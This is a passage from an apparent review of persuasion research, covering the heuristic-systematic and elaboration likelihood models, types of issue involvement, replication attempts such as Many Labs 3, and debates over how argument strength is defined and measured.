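In the second experiment, Chaiken asked students how much they typically agreed with people they liked. She expected uninvolved students to report more agreement, but the highest agreement was reported by involved students who had read a single argument from the likable speaker. She suggested that one argument had given them too little information, so they relied on their liking for the speaker.

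The table shows a similar pattern. Involved students who read only two arguments moved 2.20 points when the administrator was likable and 0.48 when he was unlikable. With six arguments, being likable didn't make him more persuasive. This pattern has only marginal statistical support, but it matches what the sufficiency principle would later predict. According to that principle, the students wanted more confidence than two arguments could give them and got some of it from their impression of the administrator.

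### How the two kinds of processing combine

A person who has started to think carefully can still use a judgment she has already made from a heuristic. Suppose the car buyer's magazine recommends a car and she then reads the car's test results. If the results are good, they and the recommendation can both raise her opinion of the car, and their effects add. If the results are clearly bad, they can override the recommendation. If they are mixed, the recommendation can bias her reading, so that she takes a middling score for a good one. Chaiken and Maheswaran found this kind of bias in 1994 with descriptions of an answering machine. Maheswaran and Chaiken's earlier experiment supported the predictions about adding and overriding.

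The elaboration likelihood model instead describes a trade-off between cues and arguments. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* claims only that cues become *relatively* less important as people think more. This makes the model more flexible than Chaiken and Ledgerwood suggest when they say that it treats the two routes as mutually exclusive.

The models still disagree about someone who thinks hard about a message from an expert and finds its arguments good. In Chaiken's model, the shortcut of trusting experts can add to the persuasive effect of the arguments. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, that shortcut should have little effect when she is thinking hard. If the source still matters, it should be mainly because she treats expertise as evidence or reads the arguments more generously.

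Experimenters have trouble telling these explanations apart because all of them predict more agreement with the expert. They usually ask people to list their thoughts and then check whether those thoughts account for the source's effect. This method depends on the lists accurately recording what people thought, and the razor experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Heuristic processing is also a narrower idea than the peripheral route. As Wood and colleagues note, the peripheral route includes conditioning, in which someone comes to like a car because she keeps seeing it next to beautiful mountains. She doesn't have to be following a rule, so Chaiken's account of when people use rules doesn't cover this case.

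### Three motives

The car buyer wants to be right about the car, which Chaiken and Ledgerwood call *accuracy motivation*. In 1989 Chaiken and her colleagues extended the model to two other motives. People with *defence motivation* want to protect a view that they already hold or that suits their interests or sense of who they are. People with *impression motivation* want to express an opinion that other people will accept.

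Any of these motives can lead to either kind of processing, but defence and impression motivation tend to make the processing selective. Someone defending a view may decide that experts know best when an expert agrees with her, but that outsiders can't be trusted when the expert disagrees. Someone who wants to get on with a stranger may choose a moderate opinion because it is unlikely to cause an argument. Most people who do this believe they are being open-minded.

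Chen and colleagues compared accuracy and impression motivation in 1996. Participants expected to discuss with a partner whether broadcasters should be allowed to announce election returns while people were still voting, and they knew which side the partner was on. They first read stories designed to make them think about either finding the truth or getting along with others. Both groups then read the same balanced essay and listed about the same number of thoughts on the issue. But those who had been thinking about getting along listed thoughts that favoured their partner's side, and ended up much closer to the partner's opinion.

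Counting people's thoughts would therefore have missed the difference. Chaiken's 1980 experiment has a related ambiguity, because students who expected a group discussion may have read carefully either to be right or to avoid looking foolish.

The sufficiency principle applies to all three motives, but what a person wants to be confident of depends on the motive. Someone with defence motivation wants to be confident that her judgment will protect her view, and she may need very little evidence to feel that confident. Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1997) showed students an opinion poll on a campus issue in which they had a stake. When the poll agreed with their interests, the students tended to adopt the position that suited them without much thought. When it went against their interests, they worked through the arguments, though in a biased way. So a persuader who tells people what they want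 to believe may meet little scrutiny, even on an issue that matters to them a lot.

### When is checking worth the trouble?

For people who do want to be right, Chaiken's contrast between reliability and economy suggests a rough rule. It is only an illustration, and people rarely do the sum. The rule is to scrutinise a claim when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of error as the person sees it, *L* is what an error would cost her and *c* is the cost of checking.

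If a shopper thinks a £10 purchase has a 10 percent chance of being a mistake that wastes the whole £10, the expected loss is £1, which doesn't justify £3 worth of effort. If the shopper sees the same chance of wasting £20,000 on a car, the expected loss is £2,000, which justifies a £150 inspection and a good deal of reading.

This assumes that checking would reveal the mistake. If an inspection finds only half of all faults, it is worth £1,000 to the buyer rather than £2,000. If she can't understand the inspector's report, the inspection may be worth nothing to her, however much the car costs. The rule differs from the sufficiency principle, under which people who are able to think keep going until they feel sure enough, whether or not the extra thought is worth the effort.

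Both depend on the person's own beliefs. Suppose the buyer trusts the seller so much that she puts the chance of a mistake at 0.5 percent. She now estimates her expected loss at £100, so the £150 inspection doesn't seem worth it. If the true chance is still 10 percent, skipping the inspection saves her £150 but leaves her with an expected loss of £2,000.

High stakes make the seller's job harder. A seller only has to get the shopper's estimate of the risk below 30 percent to stop her from spending £3 worth of effort on a £10 purchase, but has to get the car buyer's estimate below 0.75 percent to stop him from paying for an inspection. A persuader, human or AI, who can earn that much trust or make checking seem too expensive or too much work can overcome the buyer's caution without offering better arguments.

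## Does caring about an issue protect people or open them to argument?

As the car buyer showed, people can be involved in an issue for different reasons. Those reasons seem to have different effects on persuasion.

Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, pooled 38 studies and sorted them by what gave people a reason to care. They define involvement as a motivational state that arises when an attitude connects with part of a person's idea of herself. That part can be her lasting values, her ability to get what she wants, or the impression she makes on others.

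### Three ways to care

Muzafer Sherif, Carolyn Sherif and their colleagues studied *value involvement*. In their theory, a person divides the possible positions on an issue into those she accepts, those she rejects and those she neither accepts nor rejects. The more the issue matters to her sense of self, the more positions she rejects, so a message from the other side will probably fail to persuade her. Sherif, Kelly and colleagues (1973), in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, used these three groups to measure involvement. More involved people changed their attitudes less after short messages and were choosier about which speakers they believed.

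*The involvement concept*, a review of how researchers have used the term, says that in this theory such attitudes form over a lifetime. An experimenter can't easily create one in an hour. Ten of the 15 studies of value involvement therefore sorted people by how much they already cared, for instance by asking how important the issue was to them. Three others compared an issue that people cared about with one that they didn't. One of these compared the question of which careers suit men and women with the postwar status of Paul von Hindenburg.

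*Outcome involvement* comes from a goal that a person hopes to reach fairly soon. Experimenters create it by changing what they tell people. Petty and colleagues told some students that the senior exam would start next year and others that it would start in ten years. In an earlier experiment, Petty and Cacioppo told students about a plan to change dormitory visiting hours, either at their own university or at a college they hardly knew.

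*Impression involvement* is concern about what others will think of one's opinion. In 1960 Philip Zimbardo told some participants that their opinion would reveal a great deal about them, and others that it would reveal nothing. Johnson and Eagly left his experiment out because participants saw no arguments, only a friend's mark on a rating scale, but later researchers used his method. Johnson and Eagly also placed the students in Chaiken's 1980 experiment in this category, because those students expected to discuss the topic with other people. If that is right, the early experiments behind the two main dual-process models studied different kinds of involvement.

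A person can care about an issue in one way and not in another. Cho and Boster (2005), in *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, asked 283 students whether their position on abortion reflected who they were, whether their lives would change if abortion became illegal, and whether people might judge them by their opinion. Answers about values and outcomes correlated at only 0.29 for abortion, compared with 0.42 for the death penalty and 0.32 for marijuana.

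The correlation was 0.79 for toothpaste, so the distinction may not be very useful for everyday products. But few students thought their toothpaste reflected their values (the average answers were about 2 out of 7), and the high correlation may just reflect the difference between the few people who care about toothpaste and everyone else.

### What the studies found

The table gives Johnson and Eagly's average differences in persuasion between highly involved and less involved people, in standard deviations. A negative number means the highly involved people were harder to persuade. Two studies appear under both outcomes and impression.

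| Source of involvement | Studies | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Outcomes | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression on others | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The average of −0.21 across all the studies combines very different results, so it is misleading to read it as showing that caring makes people a little harder to persuade. Even the 0.02 for outcome involvement combines two opposite effects that cancel out. People with something to gain or lose were more persuaded than others by strong arguments and less persuaded by weak ones.

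Value involvement seems to protect people from persuasion, but people whose values were at stake resisted strong arguments as well as weak ones, so they would also have been slow to accept a correction if they were wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain. Three of the 15 studies had results well out of line with the rest, and without them the average effect shrinks from −0.48 to −0.32. Johnson and Eagly also excluded messages that people already agreed with, so we can't tell from their figures whether people are on guard against someone who appeals to their values instead of attacking them.

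For outcome involvement, the result is more dependable for strong arguments than for weak ones. Johnson and Eagly had to set aside only one of 18 results for strong arguments before the rest were consistent with a single effect of 0.41. For weak arguments, they had to set aside four of 17, which left an effect of −0.21. They suggest that a careful reader who finds only weak arguments may put off deciding instead of turning against the proposal, which would leave her with about the same attitude as a careless reader.

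The figures for impression involvement come from five studies. Johnson and Eagly think that people who expect an audience prefer a moderate opinion because it is easier to defend, so they don't change their minds much whether the arguments are good or bad. The change may also be superficial, since in a 1988 dissertation by Neises, the effect disappeared when the experimenter cancelled the expected discussion.

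### The results depended on who ran the study

Johnson and Eagly noticed that the predicted effects of outcome involvement came mainly from one group of researchers. They called this group "Ohio State" because Petty, Cacioppo and Michael Leippe, who also found large effects, had earned their doctorates there in the late 1970s. In the group's studies, involvement raised persuasion by strong arguments by 0.56 and lowered persuasion by weak ones by 0.58. In other researchers' studies, the figures were 0.14 and 0.01, and neither differed reliably from zero.

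Involvement widened the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments by more than one standard deviation in one set of studies and by about an eighth of a standard deviation in the other. If the second set is closer to the truth, having something at stake does little to protect people or to open them to argument.

Johnson and Eagly had 182 undergraduates rate the arguments from all the studies. The gap between strong and weak arguments was about the same for both groups of researchers, so the explanation isn't that the Ohio State researchers wrote better strong arguments and worse weak ones. They may have been better at making students feel involved, but 40 percent of the outcome studies had no suitable check on this. They may also have been less willing to publish weak results. Johnson and Eagly could not tell which of these two explanations, if either, was right.

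The evidence is narrow, too. Sixteen of the 20 outcome studies used college issues, and 11 of those were about comprehensive exams. Only one study was about social policy.

### One kind of caring or three?

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that outcome and value involvement don't need separate theories. They argued that both make people think more about an issue, and that people's prior attitudes and knowledge can bias this thinking, as in the 1986 model. Once we allow for this bias, they concluded, there is only one kind of involvement.

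Johnson and Eagly kept the three types in their reply the same year. They had already discussed this objection in the original paper, where they said that merging the types would mean accepting untested assumptions about how people were thinking. They also argued that the studies of value involvement used such varied methods that no single hidden factor was likely to explain all the results.

The pooled studies make it hard to separate the two accounts, because the kind of involvement tended to go with how much people knew about the issue. People knew a considerable amount about the issue in nine of the 15 value studies, but little or nothing in 15 of the 20 outcome studies. Johnson and Eagly acknowledge this and think the same thing happens outside the laboratory, since people's values are usually at stake on issues they have already heard a lot about.

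Their argument from varied methods is also weaker than it looks. Thirteen of the 15 value studies either sorted people by how they already felt or compared different issues. Under both methods, the more involved people are also likely to know more and have firmer opinions. Only the other two used an experimental procedure that could have tied the issue to people's values.

Even deciding which kind of involvement a study created can be difficult. In 1970 Rhine and Severance gave students at the University of California a message about raising tuition fees. Johnson and Eagly classed the study under value involvement because the issue was so heated that students had marched on the State Capitol, though it also looks like outcome involvement, since the students would have to pay the fees. The study is one of three whose removal brings the average for value involvement down to −0.32.

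The table offers slight support for Petty and Cacioppo. If caring always makes people think more, the gap between strong and weak arguments should widen even when values are at stake. It widens by 0.30, and there is also a general resistance to the message. But this increase comes from comparing different studies with different messages, and it shrinks to 0.10 without one outlying study.

Better evidence comes from *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation that Eagly supervised at Purdue. In two experiments, outcome involvement made people respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments, but only when they knew little about the topic. The first experiment relied on people's own reports of how much they knew, while in the second the experimenter varied their knowledge.

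Knowledge therefore matters, as Petty and Cacioppo said. One study in the meta-analysis also supports this. Its message argued for essay exams over multiple-choice exams, a subject students knew well from experience, and having a stake in the issue did not make them more open to strong arguments. But neither the dissertation nor this study tied the issue to people's values while keeping their knowledge the same, so neither can settle whether there is one kind of involvement or three.

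The dispute matters most for someone with strong principles and little information. Petty and Cacioppo would expect her to be fairly open to a good argument unless she already has a firm opinion, while Johnson and Eagly would expect her to resist it either way. Cho and Boster showed with a questionnaire that researchers can measure the types of involvement separately, but they didn't try to persuade anyone. Their results only partly fit the theory. As they expected, value involvement was associated with extreme attitudes on all three social issues, but on abortion and marijuana, outcome involvement had an even stronger association.

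Both sides agree that when people care about an issue because they stand to gain or lose from it, and have no settled view, caring makes them respond more to the quality of the arguments. It does not make them resist persuasion in general.

### What gets through the filter

Outcome involvement works like a filter that lets strong arguments through and holds weak ones back. Some rough arithmetic with Johnson and Eagly's averages shows who benefits. Suppose a fraction *q* of a persuader's messages have strong arguments and the rest have weak ones. The persuader does better with an involved audience than an uninvolved one if

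0.31*q* > 0.26(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is more than about 0.46. So a persuader whose arguments are strong at least half the time should prefer people who have something at stake. On the figures from outside the Ohio State group, even weak arguments cost the persuader nothing extra.

Moderately strong arguments can be enough. The undergraduate raters, who saw only short summaries, gave the strong arguments in the outcome studies an average of 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 15, and the weak ones 6.9.

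The arguments don't have to be sound either, because researchers define strength by readers' reactions. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) cites the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe on this definition. If careful readers in an experiment reacted the same way to the "strong" and "weak" arguments, researchers could conclude that the arguments hadn't really differed in strength, so the result would not count against the elaboration likelihood model. Careful readers therefore favor arguments that seem convincing on reflection, and they will reject a false claim only if they can see that something is wrong with it.

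Suppose a 58-year-old nurse has to decide this month whether to keep a pension that pays a guaranteed income for life or move the money into an investment fund. She has never thought much about pensions. She has also campaigned on one side of the abortion debate since she was a student, though a change in the law would no longer affect her own life.

Suppose someone who wants her to choose the fund sends her a message. If it says only that a colleague moved his pension and has since bought a boat, it will probably impress her less than it would a 25-year-old nurse, because she is looking for reasons and this is a poor one. If it compares fees, inflation and what her husband would receive after her death, it will probably impress her more than it would the younger nurse, who would skim it. This is true even if the sender made up the fees, because she doesn't know enough to challenge them.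 If she had worked in pensions for thirty years, she would probably have a settled view, and her stake in the decision might make little difference to how she took the message.

The same sender then argues against her position on abortion. Strong arguments may persuade her more than weak ones, but either will probably move her less than someone who doesn't connect the issue with their principles. If she expects to discuss the message at a meeting with colleagues whose views she doesn't know, she may express a more moderate opinion than she holds, then return to her old one if the meeting is cancelled.

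So the sender is more likely to change the nurse's mind about the decision that affects her income for the rest of her life than about the law that won't affect her. A persuader can also try to change the kind of involvement she feels. Cho and Boster suggest that campaigners might emphasise practical consequences when their audience's values conflict with their position. The sender could drop the moral case and tell the nurse how the new law would affect staffing on her ward, where she has a stake and perhaps no fixed opinion.

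## How well have the classic findings been replicated?

Johnson and Eagly found the predicted effects of outcome involvement mainly in studies by one group of researchers, so independent replication is important, but few researchers have attempted it. The largest replication tested a personality trait instead of involvement. The most complete replication of the razor experiment mostly failed, partly because its materials didn't work.

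### People who enjoy thinking

In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested whether argument quality matters more to people with a high need for cognition, the trait of enjoying thinking. They invited students who had scored in the top or bottom third on a questionnaire, and gave them strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam at their own university. Students found the strong arguments more compelling overall, but the gap was wider among those who enjoyed thinking. This interaction explained about 17 percent of the variation that the study's other effects didn't explain, compared with only 3 or 4 percent for the interactions in the 1981 exam experiment.

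Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the study at 20 sites in the United States and Canada as part of *Many Labs 3*. They mainly wanted to test whether the results of psychology experiments depend on when in the semester students take part, so they fitted ten short tasks into a session of about half an hour.

The 2,365 students in this part of the project again rated strong arguments as more compelling than weak ones. But judging from the F values of the two studies, the gap was only about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 2.4 in the original, and need for cognition made no detectable difference to it (p = 0.72). The sample was large enough to rule out an interaction close to the original size, since the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval was 0.2 percent of the variation.

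Ebersole and colleagues doubted that their questionnaire alone could explain the missing interaction in so large a sample, although it was shorter than the original and measured the trait less reliably (0.67 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect). The small gap between strong and weak arguments might also have left little for the trait to affect, but sites with wider gaps showed, if anything, less of an interaction. The interaction was still absent when the researchers kept only the students in the top and bottom thirds on the trait.

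The outcome they analysed may also have been a poor test of the model, because it was the students' rating of the arguments, not their attitude to the exam. Wood and colleagues' less knowledgeable students showed that people can recognise a strong argument without being swayed by it. Asking people to rate an argument also makes them evaluate it, even if they otherwise wouldn't have. This doesn't explain the whole discrepancy, though, since students in the 1983 study rated the arguments too.

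Petty and Cacioppo replied with a list of possible flaws in the Many Labs protocol. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) then tested some of them and found the interaction with a revised protocol but not with the Many Labs one. This seemed to explain why the Many Labs replication had failed.

Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that study in nine places with 1,219 people. The revised protocol again produced the interaction (p < 0.001), but it was much smaller, with an f² (explained variation divided by unexplained variation) of 0.025. That is about 2.4 percent on the measure used above, a seventh of the 1983 figure. The estimate by Luttrell and colleagues was well above the new one and lay outside its 95 percent confidence interval of 0.006 to 0.056.

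The nine-site study did not replicate the revised protocol's advantage over the Many Labs protocol (p = 0.135), which weakens the case that the older protocol caused the failure in Many Labs 3. There is fairly good evidence that people who enjoy thinking respond a little more to argument quality, but no good explanation of why Many Labs 3 didn't find this. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised protocol, with large samples, which seems sensible.

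None of these studies tests involvement. The heading over this part of Many Labs 3 mentions "issue involvement", but all the students read about an exam at their own university. Experimenters also can't assign people to enjoy thinking, and those who do may differ from others in what they know or how well they read. In the elaboration likelihood model, enjoying thinking and being involved both work by making people think more, so a weak result for one should lower our confidence in the other somewhat. But this evidence is indirect, because someone who doesn't enjoy thinking may still think hard about whether she will graduate.

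An online atlas of replications rates the result more favorably. FORRT's entry for the 1983 study, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, lists Many Labs 3 as the only replication and records the outcome as "mixed". That rating is generous to the model, because the interaction was the part that tested it. Students would be expected to find strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, since researchers choose the arguments because readers have already reacted to them differently.

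### The razor advertisement in three countries

In *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (2015), Kerr, Schultz and colleagues repeated the 1983 razor experiment with students in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They kept the fictitious Edge razor, the booklets and the choice of a free gift, and used sports stars whom students in each country might know.

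They changed the arguments because they thought claims like the one about rust would no longer seem relevant. They took new claims from the websites of Schick, Wilkinson Sword and Bic, and a panel of experts matched these as closely as possible to the originals. The table shows how well the materials worked. The last two rows give students' average rating of the razor, on a scale from −4 to +4.

| | 1983 | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
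|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 160 | 140 | 315 | 218 |
| Involved students who recalled that they would choose a razor | 93% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Students who recognised the famous endorsers | 94% | 36% | 74% | 36% |
| Rating after strong arguments | 1.65 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Rating after weak arguments | −0.35 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

In 1983 the weak arguments gave students a slightly unfavourable view of the razor, but in the replication they gave students a favourable one. The replication's weak arguments came from manufacturers' websites, which don't usually give poor reasons for buying a razor. American and Australian students found the strong arguments no more persuasive than the weak ones. An experiment can't show who responds more to argument quality if its arguments hardly differ in quality, so we can learn little about the model from these two samples.

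The British sample is more informative. It was about twice the size of the original, most of its students recognised the endorsers, and strong arguments did raise ratings, by about 0.5 points (p = 0.004). But the effect was significant only among students who were not going to choose a razor (p = 0.002), and not among those who were (p = 0.35), which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Average ratings were also higher when the photographs showed ordinary people (0.88) than when they showed celebrities (0.33).

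The British result is evidence against the model, but two problems weaken it. The effect of argument quality did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.11), so the apparent reversal could be due to chance. Also, 30 percent of the students who were supposed to feel involved could not recall which gift they were going to choose.

Kerr and colleagues replicated 3 of 27 findings, counting each country separately. They suggest that people process advertising differently in a digital world, and they doubt that weaker manipulations fully explain the failures, because some of the manipulations worked quite well. Their experiment can't really support the claim about a digital world, because the arguments, the celebrities and, in two cases, the country changed along with the decade, and there was no comparison group of less digital people.

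Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier failure, a close replication from 1990 by Cole and others, which used slightly different products and found little or no support for the model. Petty and his colleagues had argued in 1987 that such failures probably happened because replicators changed or left out critical features. No one seems to have repeated the 1981 exam experiment on the scale of Many Labs 3. That experiment manipulated involvement more directly than any study of need for cognition could.

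### What a prediction interval adds

Pooled studies give the model more support. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects by Christopher Carpenter broadly confirmed that argument quality matters more when people process a message more deeply. This is the best evidence that the pattern isn't limited to a few famous experiments. But flaws in the original studies carry over into a meta-analysis. If researchers tended to leave weak results unpublished, as Johnson and Eagly suspected some might have, the average effect will be too high.

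O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, used some of Carpenter's data for a different purpose. They reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader might make, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. For each choice, they asked how much more persuasive one option was on average and how much that advantage varied from study to study.

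Across 13 effects in the review, strong arguments were more persuasive than weak ones, with an average correlation of 0.19, or about 0.39 standard deviations. This is close to the gap in Many Labs 3, although students there rated the arguments themselves. It is also one of the larger effects in the review, where the median correlation for all 30 message choices was about 0.10. Describing what people would gain rather than what they would lose made almost no difference (0.016).

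The average effect doesn't show how much the effect varies between studies. Strong arguments could beat weak ones by 0.4 standard deviations in each of ten studies, or by 0.8 in five studies and not at all in the other five. The average would be 0.4 either way, but a persuader could count on strong arguments to help only in the first case. A *prediction interval* reflects this variation by giving the range in which the effect in a similar new study would probably fall. A confidence interval gives the range in which the average probably lies, and it can be narrow even when results vary widely between studies.

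For argument strength, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.27, so strong arguments almost certainly help on average. The 95 percent prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.08 to 0.44, which converts to anything from a small advantage for weak arguments to an advantage of nearly one standard deviation for strong ones. Results favouring weak arguments should still be uncommon, occurring in about one new study in thirteen on the usual assumption that effects are roughly normally distributed.

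The prediction intervals for 28 of the 30 choices include both positive and negative values. O'Keefe and Hoeken conclude that failed replications should be routine in this field, even when the original effect was real. A single result is therefore weaker evidence, whether it is a failure like the British razor result or a success. The dual-process models rely on quite a few single successes.

Effects might vary so much because people differ in how much they think, which is what the elaboration likelihood model is about. O'Keefe and Hoeken tested whether effects became larger or more consistent under particular conditions, such as one kind of audience. Even when they picked the condition with the largest average effect, the correlation typically rose by only about 0.06. But only half of the 30 choices had enough studies for this analysis, and most of the conditions were ones that are easy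 to code from a published report, whereas how hard people were thinking is usually not easy to code.

The review also questions whether the early experiments were large enough. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, a study needs about 195 people. If the effect should appear only when involvement is high, the study needs another 195 people with low involvement, for a total of 390. The exam experiment had 145 students and the razor experiment had 160. Either their materials were unusually powerful, or their results were partly luck, or similar experiments that found no effect went unpublished.

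Most such experiments also compare a single strong message with a single weak one, so the result may reflect some peculiarity of that pair rather than message strength in general. O'Keefe and Hoeken recommend using several pairs of messages per experiment.

Recent work has mostly tested related claims. *The paradox of argument strength* (2024) reports four experiments on topics such as railway construction and full-body health checks, in which adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made it less persuasive. This fits the 1984 finding that extra weak arguments made involved students less persuaded, and it suggests that people average the strength of arguments instead of adding it up. But neither these experiments nor the 2024 experiments on tone of voice compared people who had a stake in the issue with people who didn't.

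### Is the prediction true by definition?

O'Keefe objected in 1990 that researchers define strong arguments by readers' reactions, so finding that strong arguments persuade people who think carefully is not a discovery. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* recounts that he compared it to a study showing that bachelors are unmarried.

The objection is right about half of the model's prediction. The definition settles how careful readers will react, but careless readers might respond to argument quality just as much. So the definition didn't guarantee that the gap between strong and weak arguments in the exam experiment would be narrower for students who thought the exam was ten years away. Similar predictions have failed in Many Labs 3 and among the British students, which is the best evidence that this one can be wrong.

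The way researchers measure thinking can also be circular. Simply Psychology points out that they seldom measure elaboration directly, and usually infer it from the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments. If the size of the gap is taken to show how hard people were thinking, no gap could count against the model. Researchers avoid this problem if they predict who will think harder from something other than the gap, such as the date of the exam, before they see the results.

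But when a prediction made in this way fails, defenders can still blame the arguments, as O'Keefe warned, or say that people weren't really thinking. Sometimes they will be right, as with the American and Australian razor advertisements. Such an explanation is an excuse only if nobody tests it. Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested theirs and found partial support for it.

Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that journals expect an original study to rule out rival explanations of its results, and should expect the same of a replication. They are especially concerned that the same measures may not work the same way in a new sample. An argument that impressed students in Missouri in 1981 may not impress students in Toronto in 2014. Their concern is fair, but the standard applies to the original experiments too. In the razor experiment,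 the lists of thoughts used to measure thinking didn't show that involved students had thought more.

### What makes an argument strong?

Defining argument strength independently of readers' reactions would remove the first circularity. Areni writes in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion* that researchers have generally treated argument quality as a convenient tool, relying on pretests or their own judgement to tell strong arguments from weak ones. That is good enough for detecting whether people are thinking, but not for explaining why one argument works better than another.

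Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, divided argument quality into how likely the exam is to have the claimed effect and how desirable that effect would be. For example, students would want the exam to raise their starting salaries, whether or not it actually would, but they wouldn't want it to make them more anxious. When Areni and Lutz had people judge Petty and Cacioppo's arguments, the strong and weak ones differed in desirability but not in likelihood.

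If that is right, the involved students in the exam experiment may not have thought very hard. They could have recognized that higher salaries are good and anxiety is bad without asking whether the exam would cause either.

In *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, assessed 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments using a standard list of critical questions, such as whether the evidence had another plausible explanation. About 25 percent of the answers for the weak arguments were unfavourable, compared with 3 percent for the strong ones. So the judges, applying these criteria, favoured the same set of arguments as readers did.

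The judges also found that the weak arguments were worse on both likelihood and desirability. The people in Areni and Lutz's study had apparently missed the flaws in likelihood. Even the strong arguments had some of these flaws. One was that average grades had risen by 31 percent at Duke University after it introduced the exam, but by only 8 percent at similar universities without one. The judges could think of other explanations for this, such as students no longer spending time on irrelevant subjects.

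Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied likelihood, desirability and involvement separately, and found that arguments promising more desirable effects were more persuasive. Hoeken, Fikkers and colleagues (2022), in *The Perceived Convincingness Model*, partly defend judging arguments by readers' reactions. They argue that the feelings an argument produces can be a crude but relevant sign of whether it is acceptable, relevant and sufficient, so trusting those feelings is sometimes rational.

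People can judge one part of argument quality better than the other, which affects what a personal stake can protect them from. Most people can tell whether they would like a higher salary or a safer pension. To judge whether a proposal would bring it about, they need to know something about causes and evidence, and they may miss the flaws even when they look for them. A persuader who is free to promise anything can easily choose a benefit people want, and then only has to convince them that the proposal would deliver it, which they are worse at judging.

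## Do surface cues stop working when a decision matters?

Someone who can't tell whether a pension fund will deliver what its seller promises may rely on the seller's reputation instead. Yet in the exam and razor experiments, the commission's name and the famous athletes had little or no effect on involved students. Later research suggests that involvement stops such cues from working only under some conditions, and that many important decisions don't meet them.

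### When the evidence is mixed

In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), Chaiken and Maheswaran looked for a cue that would still influence people who were thinking hard. As Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe the experiment, participants read about a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100. To make the task important, the experimenters told some of them that only a few people were giving opinions, that each opinion would carry a lot of weight, and that the machine would be sold in their area. They told the others that they belonged to a large group, that individual opinions didn't matter much, and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

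The description was about 450 words long and always favoured the machine. It supposedly came from either *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mix of both.

When the task was unimportant, participants liked the machine more if the description came from the magazine, and the quality of the arguments made no difference. When the task was important, the effect of the source depended on the arguments. If the two clearly conflicted, as when the magazine gave weak arguments, only the arguments mattered. If they agreed, each had its own effect. If the arguments were ambiguous, the source influenced opinions both directly and by affecting what people thought as they read. The same mixed description prompted more favourable thoughts when people believed it came from the magazine.

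So the source lost its influence on careful readers only when clear arguments contradicted it. Half of the combinations in the exam experiment had this conflict, pairing the commission with weak arguments or the high-school class with strong ones. Chaiken and two colleagues pointed out in 1989 that such designs are poor at detecting any extra effect of the source.

Important decisions outside the laboratory often involve mixed evidence. A pension comparison might show that a fund has low fees, a good ten-year record and two terrible years. A nurse who studies the comparison closely still has to decide how much the terrible years matter, and her opinion of the person who sent it can influence that judgment. This is consistent with the elaboration likelihood model, in which a source can bias careful thinking, and contradicts only the simpler idea that careful thinking makes the source irrelevant.

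Two other experiments found something similar. Psychologists generally expect a sad mood to make people read more carefully, and in *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), a credible source influenced sad students more than happy ones when the arguments were ambiguous. The source also biased their thoughts about the message. In Darke and colleagues' opinion-poll experiment, the involved students had no arguments to read, but they came up with thoughts that favoured the majority's side, which then influenced their opinions.

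If attitudes last longer when people have thought about them, a cue that biases careful thought could have a more lasting effect than one that sways a careless reader, and the involved person would also remember having reasons for their view.

### One route or two?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) make a more radical objection in *Persuasion by a Single Route*. They argue that cues and arguments persuade people in the same way, and call their theory the *unimodel*.

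Suppose an environmental expert says that governments should ban the refrigerant freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener agrees because she already believes that we should ban anything that thins the ozone layer. Another has no view about ozone but agrees because he believes that experts are usually right. The first listener is responding to an argument and the second to a cue, but both apply a general rule to a particular fact. Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to tablets and caplets of the same painkiller, which may differ in strength but work in the same way.

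Many experiments have found that involvement makes arguments matter more and cues matter less. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that this is because the experimenters usually made the cues easier to take in. In the 13 well-known experiments they examined, the cue was usually much shorter than the arguments, and it always came before them or at the same time. In the exam experiment, a brief statement about the author preceded eight developed arguments. Involved students may have responded more to the arguments only because the arguments took more work, and they were the ones willing to do it.

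To test this, Kruglanski and Thompson made the information about the source long. About 100 students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker and then his letter in favour of a senior exam. The résumé said either that he had published and lectured on university curricula or that he had worked on physical education for schoolchildren with special needs. Everyone read the same letter, which mixed four fairly weak arguments with two strong ones.

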